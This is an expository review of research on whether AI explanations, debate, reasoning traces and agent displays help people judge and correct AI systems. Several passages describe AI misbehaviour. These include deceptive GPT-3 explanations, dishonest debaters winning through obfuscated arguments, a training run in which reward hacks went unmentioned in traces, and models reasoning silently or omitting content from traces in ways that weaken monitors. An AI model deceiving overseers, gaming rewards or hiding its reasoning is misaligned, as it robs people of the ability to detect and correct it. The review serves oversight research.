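Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied deliberate deception in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, whereas the explanations discussed so far were wrong by accident or for an experiment on reliance. They had GPT-3 complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for news headlines and trivia. The 1,192 participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their rating.

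False verdicts misled people more when they came with an explanation, though the verdict alone accounted for most of the effect. A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding an explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a false verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and adding an explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is limited evidence that lies are more persuasive, because someone who already believes a true headline can't raise their rating much when the AI agrees, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The labels on the trivia items are also questionable. The paper's example treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, although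 flight recorders are orange. The results for news headlines come from a separate set of items.

People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not clearly better at resisting deceptive explanations, and those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to believe it after reading one. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the explanation's logic was faulty, meaning that its reasons could be true without the verdict being true. For example, a nationwide bus tour would not show that an organisation had announced some other event. A stronger model could presumably avoid such errors.

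Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used a much more capable model, GPT-4.5, and let it argue in conversation. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the last of these five, it always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded students 82% of the time when arguing for a false answer and 76% when arguing for a true one, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates are unusually high partly because the researchers chose a last question that each student had answered with little confidence.

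The students learned the correct answer after every conversation, which made them somewhat less likely to be persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong. An assistant that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 95% of students on the last question, while one that had been wrong in all four still persuaded 61%.

Another experiment, with 128 students, removed the feedback, and the assistant's record no longer affected how persuasive it was. The researchers report that without feedback people adopted a consistently wrong assistant's answer 48% of the time and a consistently right one's 38% of the time. If the arguments had mainly been informative, the students should have been able to use them to tell good assistants from bad ones. In a further experiment, conversations were much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer.

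### Helping the people who check AI output

Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers. If raters reward convincing answers instead of correct ones, the model learns to be convincing. As models take on work that raters can't easily judge, developers want other AI systems to help rate it. Supervising systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge unaided is called scalable oversight.

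The *Cognitive Science* research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute lists as an open question whether raters tend to ignore an AI assistant's help or follow it slavishly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant, which would defeat the purpose of having a human rater.

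*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tests this question directly. The researchers built an AI fact-checker and applied it to 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. The fact-checker searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

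The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Letting the human majority decide those sentences gives about 30 more correct verdicts (280 × (0.713 − 0.605)) and raises overall accuracy to 89.3%.

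The researchers then tested nine kinds of assistance on new groups of about 70 raters each. Here is how individual raters did on the 280 difficult sentences:

- With no help, they were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker was right and 61.5% when it was wrong.
- With its search results and selected quotations, they scored 79.3% and 64.0%. This was the only kind of help that significantly improved their overall accuracy.
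- With its reasoning and verdicts as well, they scored about 86% when it was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.
- A verdict with a confidence score also caused over-reliance. A verdict alone had no clear harmful effect.

These results partly answer AISI's question. Raters can ignore an assistant's help or rely on it too much, depending on what they see. They seem to have ignored plain search results, which made no clear difference to their accuracy, and followed a reasoned verdict too closely. Evidence without a verdict came closest to the ideal of helping when the AI was right and doing no harm when it was wrong. Raters over-relied on the assistant even though the researchers had warned them in several places that its information might be misleading.

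Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, the highest in the study, when people given evidence decided the difficult sentences. Some of that gain may come from practice, because the comparison group had worked in an earlier round. By the last round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. The quotations no longer helped them, and the full display with reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly less accurate on the difficult sentences. Assistance that helps new raters can therefore make experienced raters less accurate.

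### Two opposed arguments

If a model can argue for any answer, one remedy is to have it argue both sides, much as Miller's evaluative AI gives evidence for and against each option. A related idea in AI safety research is debate, where two copies of a model defend different answers and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer.

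The best argument for debate is that, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more skilled. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), human judges in that study were right 88% of the time after reading debates, compared with 60% without them. However, the debaters could read a source text that the judges could not, so part of the benefit may have come from facts the judges would not otherwise have seen.

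In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text, using Claude Opus 4.5, which argues far better than the models in most earlier studies. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and chose again after reading a debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. There was no real change among people who questioned a single consultant instead (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

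This is encouraging, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The debate group also started below 50%, so people who just gave up a mistaken belief and guessed would have improved. The two groups ended nine percentage points apart.

Experiments that simply show people both arguments side by side have found a trade-off like the one in Sekwenz and colleagues' study of illegal posts. Among the fact-checkers in the first table, seeing both arguments raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's usual verdict was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the verdict was right. At those rates, showing both arguments would improve overall accuracy only if the model was wrong more than 40% of the time.

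Palod and colleagues found a smaller drawback to showing both sides. Participants who saw a one-sided argument accepted 58.0% of wrong answers and 74.0% of right ones, while those who saw arguments for and against accepted 46.9% and 67.7%. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences may not hold up in a larger study. In Google DeepMind's experiment, showing raters two opposed analyses neither helped when the fact-checker was right nor hurt when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the analyses.

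Opposed arguments are least useful when the dispute depends on a fact that the reader can't check. One false claim in the fact-checking experiment was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT repeated that he ranks third when arguing for the claim and put him fifth when arguing against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader can't tell from the arguments which is true, but could settle it at once with the Wikipedia passage. Si and colleagues found that opposed arguments were not significantly better than the passages, whether ChatGPT's usual verdict was right or wrong.

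A skilled debater can also hide a flaw where the opponent can't find it. AISI cites human experiments at OpenAI in 2020 in which dishonest debaters could win through ambiguous language or "obfuscated arguments". For example, if a proof has a hundred plausible steps and one is wrong, the honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to point to the faulty step, which looks to a judge like having no answer. Training may encourage such tactics. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which training models through debate improved their mathematical reasoning but also taught them to exploit the judge.

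Cross-examination addresses the ambiguity by letting the opponent question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. This makes it harder for the debater to redefine a vague phrase after the opponent objects. Theorists have proposed a different protocol, prover-estimator debate, to address hidden flaws. AISI lists testing it with human participants as an open problem.

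## Does reading a model's reasoning trace help the user?

Before Alice's language model files Bob's message under sports, it writes a reasoning trace. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, and everything it has written so far becomes input for what comes next, so the trace works like scratch paper, holding intermediate results for later steps. The model did not generate it to inform Alice, though she might take it for an explanation. Developers largely train reasoning models by rewarding right answers, and the reward doesn't depend on whether anyone can follow the trace.

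*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites a proposal to treat a trace as an "externalized computational state" instead of a message. A position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), objects to calling the text "reasoning" at all. It reports that models trained to answer questions often reached the right answer after an incorrect trace, and that one model became more accurate after training on traces with steps arbitrarily removed. A user who finds a mistake in a trace therefore has a reason to check the answer, but the answer may still be right.

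Whether people can follow a trace is separate from whether it is faithful. The trace "Bob mentions hockey, so this is sports" is easy to follow, but it would be unfaithful if Bob's name had determined the answer. Several pages of half-finished sentences might include everything that influenced the answer and still be useless to Alice.

### Can people follow it?

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of trace on questions about which facts in a person's life were true at the same time. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind. Each rater saw five examples, each with the facts, the question, the model's answer and the trace.

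One group read raw traces from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model whose full traces are available. A second read GPT-4o-mini's summaries of those traces, each under 100 words. A third read GPT-4o-mini's explanations of why the answers were right, and the fourth read short, correct traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts.

| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Raw traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program-made traces |
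|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The researchers also trained four small language models on each kind of trace. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on raw traces. The program-made traces, which people found easiest to follow, were among the worst for training. Developers who want accurate models therefore have a reason to keep traces that people find hard to read.

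The ratings are less precise than they look. Bhambri and colleagues report fractional values as medians, but the median of 25 whole-number ratings would be a whole number, so the values are probably averages. The difference in mental demand between raw traces and summaries narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055), although the differences in effort and frustration were significant. The paper also gives its sample size as 100 people in one passage and 125 in another.

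A bigger limitation is that nobody had to make a decision using the trace. Laypeople could answer the questions from the facts in front of them, so the study can't show whether a trace helps someone who doesn't already know if the answer is right. The raters scored "faithfulness" by judging whether the trace had gaps and agreed with the facts, but they couldn't tell whether the trace had produced the answer.

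### Do people make better decisions with it?

The experiment by Palod and colleagues, from the same laboratory, did ask participants for decisions. Besides the groups who read arguments for the AI's answers, one group read raw R1 traces and another read summaries of them. Everyone judged whether each of eight answers to difficult science and mathematics problems was correct. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

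| | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted right answers | 60.4% | 75.0% | 66.0% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 54.2% | 54.0% | 51.0% |

These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people without informing them. People accepted wrong answers about as often with the raw trace as without it, and accepted more of the right ones. Overall, they judged 60.4% of answers correctly with the raw trace, 56.2% with the summary and 53.8% with neither. With only about 200 judgements per group, those differences could be due to chance, so the experiment also doesn't establish that traces help.

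The paper's best evidence against traces is that people accepted the AI's answer 86.7% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. The paper's figures imply that the AI was right in about 55% of the helpful cases and 44% of the unhelpful ones. Finding a trace helpful was therefore only a weak sign that the answer was right, and people relied on it far more than they should have. However, they rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful simply because they had rejected its conclusion.

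People directing an AI system often have to supply something it doesn't know. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) tested this situation by giving people a relevant fact and telling them that the AI lacked it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% with a brief version and 81.7% with an extensive one. Both versions raised agreement by only about four points, but they did so when people had a specific reason to depart from the AI's advice.

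Some of a trace's influence may come from users seeing that the system took time. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), chatbot users interpreted the time a "thinking" display stayed on screen as effort. Those whose chatbot presented itself as an expert said they trusted it more and were more willing to accept its suggestions. These are self-reports, but they suggest that a trace can affect trust before anyone reads it.

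People who are looking for mistakes in reasoning can find them if the reasoning is short. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats and planted a single error in some of the examples. The table shows three of the formats.

| | Plain steps | Plan, then steps | Ordered subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
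| Found the step with the planted error | 95.5% | 57.1% | 90.5% |
| Saw an error where there was none | 7.7% | 19.2% | 20.8% |
| Chose this format as their favourite | 22% | 26% | 22% |

Participants most often chose the subproblem format as the best for critical evaluation, yet it caused the most false alarms. Each percentage in the first two rows comes from only about 25 judgements, so there were roughly two false alarms with plain steps and five with each of the other formats. The difference between plain steps and plans in finding errors is much larger and harder to attribute to chance.

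Lim and colleagues used tidy reasoning of about four steps, written in response to a prompt. A raw trace can run to thousands of words and contain mistakes that the model later corrects, so a wrong step takes longer to find and is weaker evidence that the answer is wrong. Readers also have to check for mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which used deliberately flawed reasoning, people who trusted and agreed with the model more were less likely to notice the errors. Trust may make readers check less, or finding an error may make them lose trust.

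### Did these reasons produce the answer?

Researchers can test a trace's faithfulness by altering it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut traces short or inserted mistakes, then had the model finish its answer. ("Chain of thought" is another name for a reasoning trace.) If the answer stays the same however the trace is changed, the model probably didn't depend on the trace. In systems that let people edit a trace, an edit can redirect the model only if the answer depends on the trace.

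Lanham and colleagues found that larger, more capable models often produced less faithful reasoning than smaller ones, and that models were less faithful on easier versions of addition problems. This is probably because a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning for a problem it can solve without doing so. Later work cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* supports this, finding that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to get the answer. Other work it cites describes "performative" reasoning, in which the model keeps producing steps long after it has settled on an answer. Filing an email is easy for a modern model, so a trace from Alice's sorter may be less faithful than one from a hard mathematics problem.

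Hint tests look for an influence that the trace leaves out. They work as follows:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check how many of those traces mention the hint.

Suppose the hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and 12 of those 40 traces mention it, so the model scores 30%. In the other 28 traces, a reader would see an argument for C but no mention of the professor.

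Two of the best-known hint studies are Turpin et al. (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, both showed that models often base their answers on a hint without mentioning it.

Models built for reasoning may produce more faithful traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three of them, including DeepSeek R1, were substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models. That study used only one kind of hint, which tests whether a model goes along with an opinion in the prompt. The paper also describes a study which found that traces were frequently unfaithful in natural settings too, without planted hints.

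Researchers disagree about what it means when a trace doesn't mention a hint. Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that chain of thought is not explainability. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. In the terms used for Alice's mail sorter, a trace that leaves out the professor is incomplete, but the steps it contains may still be sound. A model might lean towards C because of the professor and then rely on a correct argument for C that it would not otherwise have found.

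The reply fairly criticises the view that every omission makes an account false. However, its experiments used models with three to eight billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. It also does little to help a person who has to correct the system. If Bob's name influenced the sorter and the trace mentions only hockey, Alice will correct the wrong thing, even if every sentence about hockey is true.

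### Why safety researchers still want traces

A trace can be useful evidence even when it is a poor explanation. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers monitor traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They acknowledge that this method, like every other known method of oversight, misses some misbehaviour.

The monitor, often another AI model, has an easier job than the user. Suppose an agent misbehaves in ten of 1,000 tasks and its traces reveal this in six of them. A monitor that reads all 1,000 traces could catch six cases that might otherwise go unnoticed. But a user who reads one trace and finds nothing suspicious learns little, because the chance of misbehaviour in that task falls only from 1% to about 0.4%.

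Korbak and colleagues also warned that this opportunity is fragile, and a training run at Google shows one way to lose it. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run that penalised "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a model its reward without properly doing the task. The penalty was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

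Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same period, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, so a person reading the traces would have thought the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

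This was a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run with the reasoning no longer visible to the training process, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google uses the case to explain why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Rewarding traces that users like calls for the same caution, because it would also influence the text instead of the behaviour.

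A model can also conceal things in its trace if it can control what it writes there. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026) reported that leading models had little of this ability. But *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a great deal of it, which nobody knew when the model came out because the test didn't yet exist.

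By November, OpenAI's findings were less reassuring. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied models' ability to solve problems without writing out the steps and to control what goes into the trace, both of which make traces less useful. Models that were better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could both increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

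The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its own tests in December. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

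The Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) gives the institute's main figures. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use.

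*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* independently estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is probably 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models would pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, which OpenAI says was unintentional. A user may therefore get a trace that covers less of the work, or no trace at all.

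The decline may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model for traces that carry information about its output. The measure they use is mutual information:

*I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)*

*H* stands for uncertainty. If the sorter is equally likely to choose either folder given only Bob's message, the uncertainty is one bit. The trace carries one bit of information if it lets a reader predict the folder every time, and none if the reader still has to guess. Bakker and Anwar used the formula to train three models whose traces had become less useful for monitoring, one of them through training against a monitor, and it helped in every case. But the formula doesn't reward a trace for being short or easy to read, so this training could benefit an automated monitor more than it would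 Alice.

### Should users see the trace or a summary?

Palod and colleagues note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appears to be a condensed version of the reasoning trace. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models produce both a trace and a summary, but according to Bhambri and colleagues, OpenAI intended only the summary for people to read.

The main reason to show users a summary instead of the raw trace is that it takes less effort to read. Raters found summaries easier to follow and much less frustrating, and few people will read thousands of words to check one answer. If users never see the raw trace, a company also has less reason to train the model to make it tidy or agreeable, which lowers the risk of repeating Google's accident. Summaries may become more necessary if traces get harder to read. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the UK's AI minister as saying that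 independent testers found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret".

Making reasoning easier to read has not yet helped people judge answers better, though. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 37 people read reasoning written for the user and 43 read standard reasoning. The first group rated their version easier to use (6.09 against 5.69) and more useful, but they were not significantly better at judging whether answers were right or at correcting the mistakes they noticed. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people did slightly worse with summaries than with raw traces, though the difference could be due to chance.

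The main objection to summaries is that they are usually written by a second model and based on a trace that may already be incomplete. Suppose 60% of traces mention the factor that decided the answer, and summaries keep that factor 80% of the time when it is there. The user then sees it in 48% of cases (0.6 × 0.8). A summary can't restore what the trace left out, and it can make the remaining argument look more orderly than it was. The user may also get no summary at all. According to Astra's model card, as quoted by The Stack, up to 80% of reasoning summaries were missing when the UK institute ran long simulated cyberattacks.

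On this evidence, it is better to show Alice a summary first, provided that she can open the raw trace and that a monitor reads the trace even if she doesn't. The summary's content matters more than its length. If the model considered the project folder and then rejected it, a summary that mentions only the hockey final would be accurate and pleasant to read, but it would omit the one detail that might make her check where Bob's message went.

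## What should an AI agent show so that a person can redirect it while it works?

Suppose Alice's agent is about to sort her 40 unread messages and archive her old sports mail, and Bob's message about the project review is in the sports folder. To keep it out of the archive, she has to notice the mistake beforehand and be able to intervene. Four kinds of display can help her do this at different points in the task.

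| Display | What Alice can do | When it helps | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Add, change or remove steps | Before any mail moves | The mistake may not be in the plan |
| Editable reasoning trace | Correct an assumption | Before the agent settles on an answer | The answer may not depend on the text she edits |
| Live activity log | Pause the agent or take over | While mail is moving | She has to be watching |
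| Request for input | Answer a question, or approve or refuse an action | Whenever the agent stops | The agent may stop too late, or too often |

### Do people improve a plan by editing it?

An agent seems easiest to correct at the planning stage, before it has done anything. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. The agent wrote step-by-step plans for six everyday tasks, and three of the plans were flawed. It then carried out each main step as one action in a simulated environment. One group could change nothing, a second could edit the plan, a third could correct the agent's actions as it worked, and a fourth could do both. The table shows how often each group ended up with a correct result.

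| Task | Original plan | No control | Edit plan | Correct actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set an alarm | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
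| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly, but editing clearly affected the plans. When He and colleagues scored every plan from 1 to 5, they found that editing raised the average score for the currency exchange and lowered it for four other tasks, including all three whose plans were correct before editing.

The flaw in the currency plan was easy to miss. The user wanted to buy euros and sell dollars, and the plan put both transactions in one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it always left one out. A tutorial had explained this rule, and people could fix the plan by pressing a "Split step" button, but few got the right result.

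Of the 121 people who could edit the plans, 104 changed at least one, but they lacked a way to tell which plans needed changing. He and colleagues asked everyone whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. The paper's figures imply that, among people who couldn't edit, about 87% trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the correct ones. Some of that trust was reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan usually worked anyway. But the flawed currency plan never produced a correct result for people who couldn't edit it, and at least 80% of them trusted it. Being able to edit did not make people's trust more accurate.

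In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't have revealed this, because the agent hadn't made the choice yet. Letting people correct its actions raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, though most people still let the wrong itinerary through. This was the only task on which this kind of control significantly improved the result.

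Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and people who edited were less confident in the plan afterwards. The interface may have caused some of these effects, since it had a rigid format and did not let people return to the plan once the agent had started. Participants asked for an undo button, like the one in EluciDebug.

Better models will probably write fewer flawed plans, so people using an editing screen would have fewer faults to fix and more correct steps they could break. A plan display therefore needs to direct attention to the doubtful part, for instance by stating the assumption behind a step. Ghosh and colleagues found that asking people to identify such an assumption reduced over-reliance on flawed plans.

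### Keeping the plan open during the work

People often don't know exactly what they want until they see some results. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 11,579 programming sessions and found that developers rarely specified a task fully at the start, and instead refined their requests as they went. A plan they can't change once work begins therefore suits them badly.

*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a research assistant whose plan the user can edit throughout. The design borrows from computational notebooks, where data scientists run a program one block at a time and look at each result before continuing. The agent proposes steps such as finding papers, choosing the relevant ones and summarising them. The user can assign any step to the agent or to themselves, edit what a step produced, and rerun the later steps from there.

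Sixteen researchers used Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface on unfinished questions from their own projects. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. They spent 33.6% of the session passively inspecting output with Cocoa and 54.1% with chat, a difference of about five minutes in a 25-minute session. They spent 15.2% of the session changing the output with Cocoa and 3.1% with chat.

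Several participants checked a list of papers before letting the agent summarise them, because every later step spent on an irrelevant paper would have been wasted. Others ran the whole plan at once and made corrections afterwards, which let them work in parallel with the agent. In a week-long trial with seven of the researchers, they kept more steps for themselves than they had in the laboratory, especially strategic decisions and the core ideas of a project.

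This is good evidence that people feel more able to steer when they can return to a particular step, but not that they produced better research. Participants rated the two systems equally useful, and Feng and colleagues did not score the results for accuracy. The chat interface also had no editable plan, so a simpler design that showed one before starting might have done as well.

Commercial systems have moved in the same direction. In March 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 Thinking an upfront plan that users can correct while the model is still working. This removes one weakness of the system tested by He and colleagues, where people could not revise the plan after work had started. Users still face the harder problem of recognising that a plausible plan is wrong. OpenAI only describes the feature, so a controlled comparison would be needed to show whether users correct wrong plans in time.

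### Editing the reasoning

A plan lists what the agent will do, but the mistake may lie in something it has assumed. Pang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Reasoning*, built a prototype called Hippo that lets people correct a model's assumptions in its reasoning trace before it answers. It uses DeepSeek R1 and works as follows:

1. The user asks a question, such as where to go for spring break, and R1 produces a trace.
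2. A second model, GPT-4o, divides the trace into topics and subtopics. "Beach destinations" might become a branch, with Miami and the Caribbean below it.
3. The topics appear on screen one at a time as a tree, each branch in full before the next begins. The user can add, edit, delete or regenerate any node, meaning any box in the tree.
4. GPT-4o flags the places where the user's own knowledge would help. If the trace wonders about the user's budget, the tree stops growing and Hippo asks.
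5. Hippo puts the edited text back where R1's reasoning had been, and R1 writes an answer from it.
6. When the user points at a sentence in the answer, Hippo highlights related nodes in the tree.

An early version stopped at every node for confirmation, which took too much of users' attention. The final version stops only at flagged nodes, and users can skip the question. People also became frustrated when two branches led to essentially the same question, so Pang and colleagues added a filter. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops any question whose similarity to an earlier one is above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1.

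Sixteen people used both Hippo and a simpler system that showed the trace as ordinary editable text. They used each system to consider a personal dilemma, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating their food.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Editable text | Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Could easily control the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 |
| Could make sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 |
| Were aware of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 |
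| Felt confident about their decision | 5.06 | 6.06 |
| Were satisfied with the answer | 5.50 | 6.06 |
| Read the answer cautiously | 3.56 | 4.31 |
| Could see themselves using it | 4.00 | 5.25 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last three were not. Since both systems allowed editing, the ability to edit can't explain the difference in control. One participant said of the plain text, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start." Even with Hippo, people rarely changed a node unless it contained a question for them.

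That suggests the questions may have mattered more than the tree, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the plain-text version had neither. A list of three good questions might have given people the same sense of control with much less to read.

The questions also have to be ones the user can answer. When a neuroscientist tried Hippo on a question about memory, it stopped at a passage where the model was "a bit fuzzy" about a mechanism, and he didn't feel like giving any input. Only the user knows their budget, but the model could have looked up the mechanism. In Alice's case, it would make sense to ask whether she keeps scheduling messages with her project mail, but not to ask what a hockey final is. Another participant remarked that frequent questions can also make the system look incompetent.

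Pang and colleagues do not claim that editing improved the answers, and personal dilemmas have no correct answer to compare them with. They also did not systematically test how the model responded to edits. Several people saw their own details in the final advice, so some edits evidently affected it, but a model can also reach its answer without relying on its trace. The highlighting in step 6 matches text by meaning, so it can also link a sentence to a node that had no influence on it.

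Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues (2025) report an improvement in accuracy in *Vis-CoT*. Their system draws the model's reasoning trace as a graph that the user can edit. The user can flag a step as doubtful, prune a step (which also deletes everything that follows from it), or graft on a new step, from which the model continues. In one example, the model correctly counts 98 legs on a farm's cows and chickens, then adds two for the farmer. The user prunes that step and the answer returns to 98.

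Vis-CoT's headline gain of 24 percentage points comes from 100 planning problems that the researchers wrote themselves. Vis-CoT scored 92% on these problems, compared with 68% for a trace that people couldn't edit. The gains on two public question sets were smaller, at 16.9 and 14.6 points. The study had 24 participants and used Llama-2-70B-Chat, now an old model.

These numbers measure a person and a model working together, and the person could type in the missing step. Anyone who notices that the farmer's legs don't count can probably solve the whole problem, but the paper gives no score for people working alone. It also reports no significance tests. Another reason for caution is that its bibliography lists the wrong authors for well-known papers, including the study of faithfulness by Lanham and colleagues. The result makes it plausible that people can repair simple reasoning, but the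 size of the gain doesn't reliably predict what users of a current system would achieve.

### Can people read a log fast enough to interrupt?

An agent that acts on the world can make mistakes that don't show up in its plan or its reasoning. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft Research system that gives users several ways to catch them. Users edit and approve a plan, then watch a text log beside a live view of the agent's web browser. They can pause the agent at any time or use the browser themselves. The details of each step collapse when the step is finished.

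In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology company used an agent on three tasks at once, with displays that let them see and interrupt everything it did. Even so, 16 of 31 results were wrong, excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches, and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from an aquarium pass. The study had no group without these displays, so it can't show how many mistakes they prevented.

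One person read in the log that the agent had added three items to the shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

An agent's omissions are also hard to spot in a log. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent never scrolled down to the section on appetisers. Each action it took looked sensible, and a list of actions doesn't show where one is missing.

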